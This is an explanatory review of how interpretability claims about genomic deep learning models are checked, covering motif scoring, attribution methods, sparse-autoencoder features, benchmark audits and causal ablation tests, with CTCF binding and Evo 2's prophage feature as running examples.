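# Verifying interpretability claims in genomic deep learning, and whether the standards transfer to other domains

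## What is being claimed when a genomic model is said to have learned a concept?

Genomic deep learning uses neural networks to predict properties of a genome, such as which stretches of DNA are active in liver cells, from the DNA sequence or from measurements of gene activity. The networks often predict well, but how they do so can't be read directly from their millions or billions of parameters. Researchers therefore look inside them, and many report that a network has learned a biological concept. Typically, they report that an internal unit of the network responds to the binding site of a particular protein. Such a claim can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for another.

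### Motifs and binding

Nearly every cell in a human body carries the same DNA. A liver cell differs from a neuron because different genes are active in it. Much of gene regulation, the control of gene activity, depends on transcription factors, which are proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Each factor prefers to bind at a motif, a short and somewhat variable pattern of the four bases A, C, G and T. The running example below is CTCF, which genomics papers usually count as a transcription factor, though it is best known for its role in chromosome structure. CTCF bound to DNA can halt the molecular machinery that pulls chromosomes into loops.

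Biologists usually write a motif down as a position weight matrix (PWM). They line up known binding sites, count how often each base occurs at each position, turn the counts into probabilities, and take the logarithm of each probability divided by the base's background frequency. The score of a sequence $s$ is the sum over positions:

$$S(s) = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{p_i(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the base at position $i$ of the motif, and $q$ is its background frequency. The table shows an invented four-position motif with a background of 1/4 for every base. Each cell gives the probability, with the log-odds score in brackets.

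| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 (−1) | 1/2 (+1) | 1/8 (−1) | 1/4 (0) |
| 2 | 1/8 (−1) | 1/2 (+1) | 1/4 (0) | 1/8 (−1) |
| 3 | 1/2 (+1) | 1/8 (−1) | 1/4 (0) | 1/8 (−1) |
| 4 | 1/8 (−1) | 1/4 (0) | 1/2 (+1) | 1/8 (−1) |

The sequence CCGG scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3, which makes it $2^3 = 8$ times as probable under the motif as under the background. TTAC scores 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so it is equally probable under both. Real motifs are longer but are scored the same way.

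The toy table's scores also depend on base composition, a weakness that real PWMs share. A random stretch of only C and G scores 0.5 on average, while one of only A and T scores −2.5. This three-point difference gives GC-rich DNA an eightfold advantage in odds, even without a binding site. And because the score is a plain sum, it treats the positions as independent, which they often aren't.

Biologists use ChIP-seq (chromatin immunoprecipitation followed by sequencing) to find where a factor binds. They fix the proteins to the DNA with formaldehyde, break the DNA into fragments, use an antibody to pull out the fragments that carry the factor, and sequence those. A place in the genome where fragments pile up is called a "peak", and researchers count a site under a peak as occupied. The map holds for one factor in one kind of cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning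 for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* that it also depends on the antibody, the sequencing depth and the mix of cells in the sample. A peak alone doesn't show that the binding affects a gene.

A motif in the DNA does not mean that the factor binds there. *DNA-Encoded Binding Affinity Shapes Robust CTCF Occupancy Across Cellular Contexts* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared test-tube measurements of how strongly CTCF binds each sequence with ChIP-seq maps from living cells. In K562, a human leukaemia cell line, CTCF occupied 44,155 sites. Another 71,915 sequences bound CTCF more strongly than random DNA did in the test tube but had no detectable CTCF in the cells. CTCF therefore occupied roughly 38% of the sequences it can recognise. Occupancy rose with binding strength, from 15.5% of low-affinity sites to 55.4% of intermediate and 88.1% of high-affinity ones. It also varied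 across tissues and cell types. About half of the 10,000 strongest sites had CTCF on them in all 61, while over three quarters of the weakest sites had it in fewer than a fifth.

PWM scores are only a modest guide to how much of a factor binds at a site. Ranparia, Fudenberg and Chaisson (2026), in *CLASH (Chromatin Loop Across-sample Score Harmonizer)*, scored 262,463 CTCF motif sites in five human cell lines and found a correlation of 0.38 between score and measured occupancy, so the score accounts for about 14% of the variance. At sites whose motif can be methylated, meaning it can carry a chemical tag that leaves the DNA letters unchanged, more methylation correlated with less CTCF (−0.41). *Identification of mammalian transcription factors that bind to inaccessible chromatin* lists further influences: how much of the factor the cell contains, whether the DNA is open or tightly packed,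 and which partner proteins are present. None of these is in the DNA sequence, which is the only input to many genomic models.

### Three kinds of model

Sequence-to-function models predict the results of laboratory assays from DNA sequence. They are trained on measurements such as ChIP-seq signal, chromatin accessibility or gene activity. Enformer, a widely used example, takes 196,608 bases as input. An output of such a model can correspond to a specific experimental measurement, such as CTCF signal in K562 cells, so one can ask directly which bases raise or lower the predicted value.

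Genomic language models are trained without such labels. Researchers hide pieces of a DNA sequence, or cut it off at some point, and train the network to predict the hidden or next piece. The Nucleotide Transformer works on blocks of six bases, while DNABERT-2 uses blocks of varying length. The network outputs only a probability for each possible piece of sequence. *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genomic language models from transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because the two terms are easily confused. Enformer is built on the transformer but is not a genomic language model, because it was trained on assay data. HyenaDNA is a genomic language model that uses a different architecture.

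Training a network to predict hidden DNA may not teach it about regulation. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, argue that the bases which determine regulatory activity are sparse, so most of the prediction task concerns background sequence. They report that language models trained on whole genomes often form less informative representations of human regulatory DNA than sequence-to-function models do. A second difficulty is that a standard genomic language model does not take cell type as an input, so it computes the same activations for a given piece of the reference genome whether the researcher is studying neurons or leukaemia cells.

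Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT take as input a profile of which genes are active in one cell, and how strongly, not DNA sequence. A concept in such a model therefore can't be a motif, and would have to be something like "these genes belong to one pathway" or "this factor switches on those genes". The second claim is much harder to establish from profiles alone, because two genes' activity can rise and fall together without one gene controlling the other.

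### Ways of looking inside

Attribution methods give each base of an input a score for its contribution to one prediction. The most direct method, in silico mutagenesis, changes one base at a time to each of the three alternatives, reruns the model, and records how much the output changes. This takes $3L$ extra runs for a sequence of $L$ bases. Gradient methods need less computation. They encode each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others, and compute the slope of the output with respect to each number.

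Both scores can miss motifs that affect the output. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either one is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1, so that $f(a,b) = \min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$. Deleting either copy leaves the output at 1, and the slope at this point is also zero. Both scores are therefore zero for each copy, although deleting both copies would take the output to 0.

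Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a reference input $x'$, for instance an all-zero or a shuffled sequence, and adding up the slopes on the straight path from there to the real input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the example, with a reference of $a = b = 0$, the slope is 1 for each copy over the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so each copy gets 0.5. DeepLIFT also gives each copy 0.5. It compares every unit's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences back through the layers as shares of the total. Mutagenesis gives the effect of a single change, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide up a total, so the two kinds of score can disagree and both be correct. The second kind also depends on the reference,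 and there is no natural choice of reference for DNA. Nagai and colleagues describe a further problem with using gradients on DNA. Gradients measure the effect of moving a little way from A towards C, but no such sequence exists, and this makes the scores noisy.

All of this concerns the input. To look for concepts inside the network, researchers use its activations, the numbers that a layer computes at each position. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Researchers label some sequences (for example, as CTCF-bound or not), fit a weighted sum of the activations to the labels, and test it on held-out sequences. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. However, a probe can only find concepts that researchers thought to label.

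Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) turn this round and look for directions without labels. An SAE is a second network, which rewrites an activation vector $h$ of $d$ numbers as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of $n$, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. In the top-k version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's language models, the encoder and decoder are

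$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

and training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ produces $n$ candidate activations, TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the matching columns of $W_{dec}$. The vector $b_{pre}$ is a learned offset. One column together with its activation $z_i$ is a feature.

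The number of active features is kept small because of a working hypothesis that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which works if only a few are present in any one input. Without a limit on $k$, endless sets of directions would rebuild $h$ equally well, with no reason to treat any one set as the network's own. Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activations, which also shrank the activations that should stay, whereas top-k sets the number of active features directly.

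The SAE's training objective contains no biology, and good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly and be "completely structure-less". People or programs name the features afterwards by inspecting the inputs that activate them, and the names are often too broad. One feature in a language model responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" still scored highly, because it covered every case in which the feature was active and the scoring barely penalized it for the many uses of "stop" on which the feature was inactive. The name "CTCF motif" could easily be too broad in the same way.

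### Encoding, use and correspondence

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a genomic language model and finds a feature that activates most strongly on CTCF motifs. This is a favourable case. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, uses CTCF as a positive control because its motif is long and distinctive enough that any valid method should find it. What can the researcher now claim?

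The weakest claim is an encoding claim, the claim that information about the concept can be read from the model's activations. *Decode-gLM* makes such claims about the Nucleotide Transformer, in which SAEs found features for over 100 types of genome annotation. Encoding claims can be useful by themselves. For example, one of these features was for a viral enhancer, although the training data excluded viral genomes, and *Decode-gLM* traced it to contamination in the reference databases.

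The CTCF feature could encode either the motif or the binding, and the two are easy to confuse even with ChIP-seq data. In the K562 counts of Yin and colleagues, 44.4% of the occupied sites were high-affinity sequences, against 3.7% of the unoccupied ones. A feature that was active on every high-affinity sequence and nowhere else would therefore be twelve times as frequent at occupied sites as at unoccupied ones, and 88% of the sites where it was active would have CTCF on them. It would look like an excellent detector of binding but carry no information beyond the strength of the motif. To support the claim that it encodes binding, the CTCF feature would have to distinguish occupied from unoccupied sites of equal affinity.

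The wording of papers can blur this distinction. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) matched features of HyenaDNA to motifs from the JASPAR database and concluded that small models capture "transcription factor binding specificity". That conclusion is reasonable if "specificity" means the sequence a factor prefers. But readers could also take it to mean where the factor binds in a cell, and the paper gives no evidence that the models capture that.

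A use claim is the stronger claim that the model's output depends on the information, and it can be false even when the encoding claim is true. For example, if the final output is a weighted sum $v \cdot h$ and the CTCF information lies along a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, a probe can read the information perfectly, but deleting it doesn't change the output. Real networks are more complicated, but their later layers can also leave encoded information unused, and even a strong correlation between a feature and an annotation doesn't rule this out. *Hidden State Genomics*, which trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a version of the Nucleotide Transformer, found that such correlations were inconsistent across layers and insufficient for causal interpretation. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, such as ablation, which removes the feature while the model runs. A genomic language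 model outputs probabilities for pieces of DNA and doesn't predict binding, so if ablating a CTCF feature changes the output, that shows only that the feature matters for predicting sequence.

The last claim, correspondence, is that what the model encodes or uses matches how the biological system works. A model can depend heavily on a feature that doesn't match the biology. For example, the supposed CTCF feature might respond to a family of GC-rich repeats that resemble the motif. Because repeats are predictable, the feature would help the model a great deal in filling in hidden bases, and ablating it would noticeably worsen those predictions, but CTCF might never bind most of those sites. Kendiukhov (2026) reported a case in single-cell models in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. He found that features of Geneformer and scGPT had specific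 causal effects inside the models and lined up with known pathways and protein interactions, but concluded that the models hold very little of the logic by which factors control genes.

Attribution scores describe how a model depends on its input, so at best they support a use claim about bases. Zhao and colleagues rightly insist that the scores represent the model's sensitivity rather than the binding of a factor. Accordingly, Zhou and colleagues test separately whether a score is faithful to the model and whether it agrees with known binding sites. This distinction is hard to draw in a literature where 86% of studies apply a single interpretability method.

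*Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* (Ali, 2026) makes three claims at once when it states that specific features of the Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 are causally used to represent "cell-type-specific TF binding, not merely motif presence". Showing that the models use these features requires an intervention. Showing that the features represent binding requires agreement with ChIP-seq data that motif strength can't explain. Cell-type specificity is the hardest claim to support, because neither model takes a cell type as input. At most, such a feature can represent a property of the sequence that tends to accompany binding in the assayed cells, perhaps a stronger motif or nearby motifs for partner proteins. That would still be worth knowing, but the feature would have the same activation at a given site in every cell type, including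 those in which the factor is absent.

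## How have such claims been checked so far?

Most papers that interpret a machine-learning model in biology offer little evidence for any of these claims, according to a survey Zhou and colleagues carried out alongside their benchmark. They searched the Web of Science for abstracts that mention interpretability, biology and machine learning, and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They had a language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read the full texts and record each paper's interpretability methods, how the researchers validated the results, how many successful examples they showed, and whether they reported any failures. They gave the model ten examples with correct answers and had it go through each paper a second time to correct its entries.

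This survey is the source of the earlier figure that 86% of studies used a single interpretability method. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection, in which someone looks at the highlighted region and judges whether it makes sense. Most of the rest used indirect evidence such as ChIP-seq peaks, or simplified synthetic data, and only 2.81% tested an interpretation with laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successes, typically without reporting how many other cases the researchers had looked at. Three good examples are easy to find among thousands of sequences even if the method fails on 98% of them, so a reader can't tell from such a paper how often the method works. Laboratory experiments don't solve this by themselves because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, researchers who test only their most confident predictions never find out about the failures.

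One of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with the language model on 98% of the entries, ranging from 100% for the number of methods to 96% for the type of validation. That is accurate enough to support figures like 86% or "nearly half", but not the 2.81% reported for laboratory experiments. That share is about 100 papers, while a 4% error rate would mean about 143 papers with a wrong entry for validation. A random sample of 100 would also contain only about three papers with laboratory experiments, so it hardly tests whether the model can recognize them. The true share is probably small, but it could easily be half or twice the reported one.

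The search also covered much more than models of DNA. An abstract could qualify by containing "feature importance", "gene expression" and any word beginning with "predict". A study that ranks genes by their usefulness for classifying tumours would match, even if it used no neural network or DNA sequence. One of the ten examples given to the language model describes a paper that uses no interpretability method and mentions interpretability only as future work. The percentages therefore describe computational biology broadly, and practice in genomic deep learning could be better or worse.

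### An audit of five attribution methods

Zhou and colleagues compared attribution methods on five transcription factors to see what these habits can hide. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases, though MAX is an odd choice because the core of its motif, CACGTG, is only six bases long. SP1 and TBP, which prefer GC-rich and AT-rich DNA respectively, test whether a method finds the motif or only the base composition around it. GATA1's short, variable motif tests whether a method can identify the right few bases.

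The researchers fine-tuned three genomic language models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and the third version of the Nucleotide Transformer (NTv3), to tell bound from unbound DNA. They used about 289,000 sequences, with bound examples centred on ChIP-seq peaks and unbound examples taken from regions without a peak, and kept chromosome 9 for testing. They then computed scores with in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. LIME makes many random changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The Categorical Jacobian changes one base and records how the model's predicted probabilities shift at other positions. This produces a score for every pair of positions, which the researchers averaged into one score per position.

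The methods agreed poorly. Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two methods rank all the positions in a sequence, averaged below 0.4 for every pair. It was highest for mutagenesis and LIME (0.373) and slightly negative for integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian (−0.021). The Jaccard similarity between two methods' lists of their 20 highest-scoring positions, which is the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was highest for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (0.494).

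Both numbers make the agreement between methods look worse than it is. Suppose two methods put the same 15 motif bases at the top of a 500-base sequence and order the other 485 at random. They agree completely about where the motif is, but their rank correlation is only about 0.09 because nearly all the ranks are random. Two lists of 20 that share $x$ positions have a Jaccard similarity of $x/(40-x)$, so 0.494 corresponds to about 13 shared positions. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients therefore agree on roughly two thirds of their top positions, although Zhou and colleagues write that they agree on fewer than half.

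Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since mutagenesis and integrated gradients measure different things and can both be right. The Categorical Jacobian differs even more, because it measures how strongly positions depend on each other rather than how much they contribute to the binding prediction, so its very weak correlation with the other methods is unsurprising. But the disagreement does mean that a researcher's choice of method partly determines which bases look important, and few of the surveyed papers justify their choice. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the methods are right, since a badly chosen reference, for example, could distort DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scores in the same way.

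A more direct check is to ask whether the bases with high scores matter to the model. In the deletion test, the researchers masked the bases of a sequence one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the predicted probability of binding. If $p(t)$ is the probability after a fraction $t$ of the bases has gone, the result is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

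A low area is good. If the probability falls from 1 to 0 once 10% of the bases are gone, the area is 0.1. An order that leaves the important bases until last gives an area close to 1. The insertion test instead starts from a fully masked sequence and restores the highest-scoring bases first, so a high area is good.

For CTCF in NTv3, mutagenesis produced the steepest drop, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian produced the slowest drops. The curves separated within the first 20 to 50 positions, roughly the length of a motif. Across the five factors, integrated gradients had the lowest area under the deletion curve in most cases, though results varied a lot between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods had areas near 1.0.

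It is doubtful that this test is fair, because the researchers masked each base with "N", the letter for an unknown base. Genomes rarely contain N's scattered among known bases, so a half-masked sequence is unlike anything in the training data. The output may change because the input is strange rather than because a motif is gone. In DNABERT-2, a single N can also change how the model divides the neighbouring bases into blocks. Random bases would look more natural, but they can create a new motif by accident. A sensible safeguard is to mask the same number of bases in random order and see how much of the drop remains. Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison in their guidelines but report no such score for their own audit.

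The areas near 1.0 for SP1 and TBP show why the safeguard matters. The classifier still predicts binding after most of the sequence has been deleted. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all five methods failed to find the bases that drive the prediction. However, there may be no small set of such bases. If the classifier relies on GC content, every G and C contributes a little, and no order of deletion would lower the output quickly. Alternatively, the classifier might give a high probability to any sequence full of N's. The insertion results for SP1 are evidence against this, because the probability recovered slowly from full masking, but running the classifier on a sequence of only N's would settle the question.

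The design of the deletion test also favours some methods. If a sequence has two interchangeable copies of a motif, mutagenesis scores both at zero, so they are deleted late and the curve stays high. Integrated gradients scores both highly, so they are deleted early and the area under the curve is smaller, which counts as better. That ranking is appropriate if the goal is to find what the prediction depends on, but mutagenesis correctly measures the effect of a single change, which is what a geneticist studying one mutation wants to know.

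### Do the scores point to the binding site?

The third part of the audit compared the methods' scores with known biology, using UniBind, a public database that lists likely binding sites within ChIP-seq peaks to the exact base. For each bound sequence with such a site, Zhou and colleagues found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured the fraction of the annotated site it covered. For CTCF in NTv3, the median was above 0.5 for all five methods, and many sequences came close to 1. For MAX and GATA1, medians were between 0.2 and 0.4, except that the Categorical Jacobian was near zero on GATA1. For SP1 and TBP, nearly every sequence scored close to zero with every method.

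The middling scores are still far above chance, since a random 10-base stretch in a 500-base sequence covers about 2% of a given site on average. A stricter baseline would be to always pick the middle of the sequence. The sequences are centred on the summits of ChIP-seq peaks, and binding sites tend to lie close to the summit, so this would also score much higher than 2%. Without that baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the success on CTCF is due to the attribution methods.

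The failure on SP1 and TBP may not be the fault of the attribution methods. The researchers matched the unbound regions to the bound ones by chromosome and length but not by base composition, so a classifier could do well on SP1 by measuring GC content. Learning the motifs would also have helped little, because UniBind lists a site in only 11% of the SP1 sequences and 5% of the TBP sequences, bound and unbound together, compared with 41% for CTCF. If half the sequences are bound, only about one bound TBP sequence in ten has an annotated site, and the classifier must recognize the rest by something else. NTv3 still reached an accuracy of 0.87 on SP1 and 0.85 on TBP. Scores that miss the motif may well be accurate for a classifier that doesn't use it. In that case, the use claim "this model relies on these bases" would be true, but the correspondence claim would be false.

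The evidence for these two factors is also limited. The database sites for SP1 cover 1,808 sequences, but these include the training data. If they are spread evenly, only about 56 lie on the held-out chromosome, compared with about 77 for TBP and 1,600 for CTCF. DNABERT-2 also reached an accuracy of only 0.587 on MAX, little better than chance if the classes are balanced, so it makes little sense to ask which motif explains those predictions. This affects the averages over models more than the overlap results above, which come from NTv3, the most accurate of the three models. The researchers also report that the low agreement between methods doesn't come from any one model or factor.

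### Equally accurate networks, different attributions

A very accurate network may not have learned the right patterns, so its attributions may be unreliable. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They trained 390 networks to tell apart two kinds of artificial 200-base sequence. One kind contained at least three "core" motifs and the other contained different motifs. The networks differed in their random starting weights, design details and techniques for preventing overfitting. Of these, 327 were very accurate, meaning that when given one random sequence of each kind, they ranked the pair correctly more than 97% of the time.

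Since the researchers had placed the motifs themselves, they could measure how clean each network's attributions were. They divided the average score at motif positions by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This signal-to-noise ratio varied widely among the 327 networks and did not correlate with their accuracy, probably because a flexible network can fit noise in its training data without predicting any worse on new data. But the fitted noise changes the slopes of the network's function, and gradient-based attributions are calculated from those slopes. Two laboratories could therefore train equally accurate models on the same data, apply the same attribution method, and find a clear motif in only one of them.

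With real DNA nobody knows the right answer at every base, so Majdandzic and colleagues proposed to measure consistency instead. A motif that matters should turn up in the attributions for many sequences, while noise should differ from one sequence to the next. Their simpler measure takes the top 10% of positions in each sequence and counts the six-letter words found there. It then compares the frequency $p(w)$ of each word with its frequency $q(w)$ in the sequences as a whole:

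$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

If one word makes up 10% of the highlighted stretches but only 1 in 4,096 of the words overall, it adds $0.1 \times \log_2 409.6 \approx 0.87$ to the total. Scattered highlighting picks up words at about their usual rate, so it adds almost nothing. A second measure averages the scores over three neighbouring positions and measures how much the resulting vectors cluster in a few directions. On the artificial data, both measures generally rose with the signal-to-noise ratio.

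They then applied the measures to 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility, meaning how open the DNA is, in 15 human cell lines. The best predictors did not have the most consistent attributions, and some networks that predicted nearly as well differed clearly in consistency. The evidence that consistency indicates quality is weaker here, because the researchers judged by eye whether the more consistent networks showed known motifs more clearly. They also acknowledge that a network that has learned a few patterns well can score higher than one that has learned many. A network that relied on the same artefact in every sequence would also be very consistent. The measures are useful for discarding noisy networks before anyone interprets them, but they can't show that the remaining networks' attributions reflect biology.

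### Labelling internal features by overlap

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually check the features against annotations, which are maps of where genes, motifs or other elements lie in the genome. If a feature is active mostly inside CTCF motifs, they label it a CTCF feature. Much of this work follows *InterPLM* (2024), in which Simon and Zou applied SAEs to ESM-2, a protein language model. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known concepts, covering 143 concepts in all. At most 46 of the model's own neurons per layer matched any concept, and these covered only 15 concepts.

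The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision $P$ is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the label, and recall $R$ is the share of labelled positions where the feature is active. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In a hypothetical stretch of a million bases, 10,000 lie in CTCF motifs. A feature is active at 12,000 bases, and 8,000 of these lie in motifs. Its precision is 8,000/12,000 ≈ 0.67, its recall is 8,000/10,000 = 0.8, and its F1 is about 0.73.

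An F1 of 0.73 is more impressive for a rare label than for a common one. A feature that is active everywhere has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the label's frequency $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.02 for the motifs in this example but 0.67 for an annotation that covers half the genome. In the K562 data of Yin and colleagues, CTCF occupied about 38% of the sequences that it can recognise. A feature active on all of these sequences and nowhere else would have an F1 of 0.55 as a detector of binding, even though it could not distinguish occupied sites from unoccupied ones.

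*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, the HyenaDNA study mentioned earlier, illustrates this procedure. Guan, He and Zhang trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's third layer, labelled human chromosome 14 with motif sites from JASPAR, and counted a feature as active above a threshold of 0.15. Some features matched single letters, such as cytosine. Others matched motifs, including two for zinc-finger proteins, with relatively high precision but variable recall. A feature with high precision and low recall is usually in a motif when it's active but misses many copies, perhaps because it responds to one version of the motif or to particular surroundings. The labels were matches to position weight matrices, so even a feature that fit them perfectly would reproduce any errors in the matrices. Guan, He and Zhang also searched thousands of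 features for matches on one chromosome and report no check on a second, so the best matches will look better on the data used to pick them than on new data.

The same problem affects comparisons between SAEs and the models they are trained on. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested features of Evo 2, a genomic language model with up to 40 billion parameters, against human genome annotations. SAE features did better than the raw embeddings, the model's own activation values, on 42 of 55 concepts, and 26 of these had an F1 above 0.7. Features from the middle layers did best, and training the SAEs on several species and longer sequences also improved the match to human annotations. This is the broadest evidence so far that SAEs make concepts in a genomic model easier to find. But an SAE's dictionary is much larger than the embedding it decomposes, so it has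 more chances of a good match for every concept. A fair control would give the raw embeddings as many candidates, for instance by adding random directions.

*Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* trained SAEs on the early layers of Borzoi, a sequence-to-function model that predicts gene activity and chromatin state. It used a motif-discovery program to match the SAE features to databases of known motifs and found hundreds of significant matches. This method starts from the places where a feature is active, so it provides little information about recall. A feature could match a motif well and still be inactive at most copies of it. Early convolutional layers also process only a short stretch of DNA at a time, so they can hardly represent anything except short patterns. Finding motifs there is therefore expected, and is little evidence of how the later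 layers combine them into a prediction.

Software now makes such labelling routine. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a library for working with genomic models, includes a module that trains an SAE and then fits regressions between its features and outside measurements such as motif presence or sequence length. The documentation describes the module as an "initial step" and not a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

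### The prophage feature in Evo 2

The best-known features come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (a preprint, then published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained an SAE on layer 26 of Evo 2 with a billion tokens of DNA, half from prokaryotes such as bacteria and half from eukaryotes such as humans. They then looked for features that were active more often in sequences containing a given concept than in others, and found features for genes, for the boundaries between their coding and non-coding parts, and for motifs in human promoters that closely resemble known binding sites. Features found in the human genome also marked gene structure in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This rules out simple memorization of the mammoth genome, but it is a fairly weak test of generalization because elephants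 and other mammals have very similar genes.

*Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), by Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the SAE, adds that the team chose layer 26 because it had the most interesting features on a first inspection. The published features are therefore weak evidence about a typical layer. Goodfire also scored many features with a variant of F1 that counts recall over whole annotated regions instead of single positions, which is more lenient for long regions. Neither account shows that Evo 2 relies on these features when it predicts DNA. Goodfire reported "early signs of life" in steering the model's output through them, but described this as work in progress.

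One Evo 2 feature, f/19746, has been checked more closely than most. It is active on prophages, which are virus genomes that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA, and on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, and the feature stayed active. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorized viral sequences. But a scrambled spacer no longer contains viral DNA. The feature must therefore be responding to something else at these sites, most likely the CRISPR repeats on either side, which means that "prophage" describes only part of what it detects.

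Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature independently on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active cleanly in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places, and a few well-chosen genome plots can leave out such failures. After smoothing and filtering, the feature reached a Matthews correlation of 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings reached 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature's score is strong for a single feature found without labels, and it makes the encoding claim for prophages one of the better supported in the field.

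The same benchmark includes a control that most SAE studies lack. Lindsey and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA using each model's activations, then repeated this with untrained copies that had random weights. For the Nucleotide Transformer, the correlation was 0.951 with the trained model and 0.583 with the untrained one. The untrained model reached more than half of the trained model's score because even random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input. A claim that a model has learned to encode something therefore has to rest on the difference between the two scores.

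Apparent errors can also be errors in the annotation. The models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, and Lindsey and colleagues reviewed them all by hand. They judged 22 to be likely prophages that the reference data had missed and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the remaining 191 showed only weak signs of a virus or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which share many genes and compositional features with prophages. Low precision for "prophage" may therefore mean that the model is wrong, that the annotation is incomplete, or that the model has detected a broader category than the label covers. An overlap score alone can't distinguish between these.

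## What does a causal test of a genomic concept involve?

A causal test changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the output, whereas an overlap score only compares a feature with an annotation. Ali combines the two in a July 2026 preprint and offers the result as a "reusable standard for interpretability claims in genomic deep learning".

Ali's protocol begins by training top-k SAEs on the hidden activations of the Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2, which yields thousands of features that match transcription factor motifs. To remove false matches, Ali compares sequences of similar composition and separates motif sites where the factor binds from sites where it doesn't. Ali then ablates individual features and measures how far the model's predictions shift. Scrambled binding labels and randomly selected features serve as two negative controls. The protocol uses public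 data and requires no new laboratory work.

Testing two models helps because they split DNA into tokens differently. The Nucleotide Transformer uses six-base blocks, and a motif can start at any of six positions within a block, so the same CTCF site can be split in six different ways. A feature that only reflected these block boundaries would be unlikely to appear in DNABERT-2 as well. However, both models were trained on real genomes, where motifs occur in the same uneven surroundings, so agreement between them does little to rule out that the feature tracks base composition or repeats instead of the motif.

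### How base composition imitates a motif

Ali reports that matching features to position weight matrices without precautions produced hundreds of spurious "TF features". As an invented example of how this happens, suppose a feature responds only to GC content and is active in 60% of GC-rich DNA windows and 10% of others. The motif of interest is itself rich in G and C, so 70% of the windows that contain it are GC-rich, compared with 30% of background windows.

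| | Motif windows | Background windows | Matched background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that is GC-rich | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| GC-rich and feature active | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% |
| Not GC-rich and feature active | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% |
| Feature active in total | 45% | 25% | 45% |

The feature is active 1.8 times as often in motif windows as in the background, although it doesn't respond to the motif. A significance test won't catch this false match. With 1,000 windows in each group, the difference is more than nine standard errors, which would remain significant after correcting for ten million comparisons. More data would make the match look more certain. The feature would also pass the test for every other factor with a GC-rich motif, as would every other feature that tracks GC content. In a dictionary of thousands of features,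 this can easily add up to hundreds of false matches.

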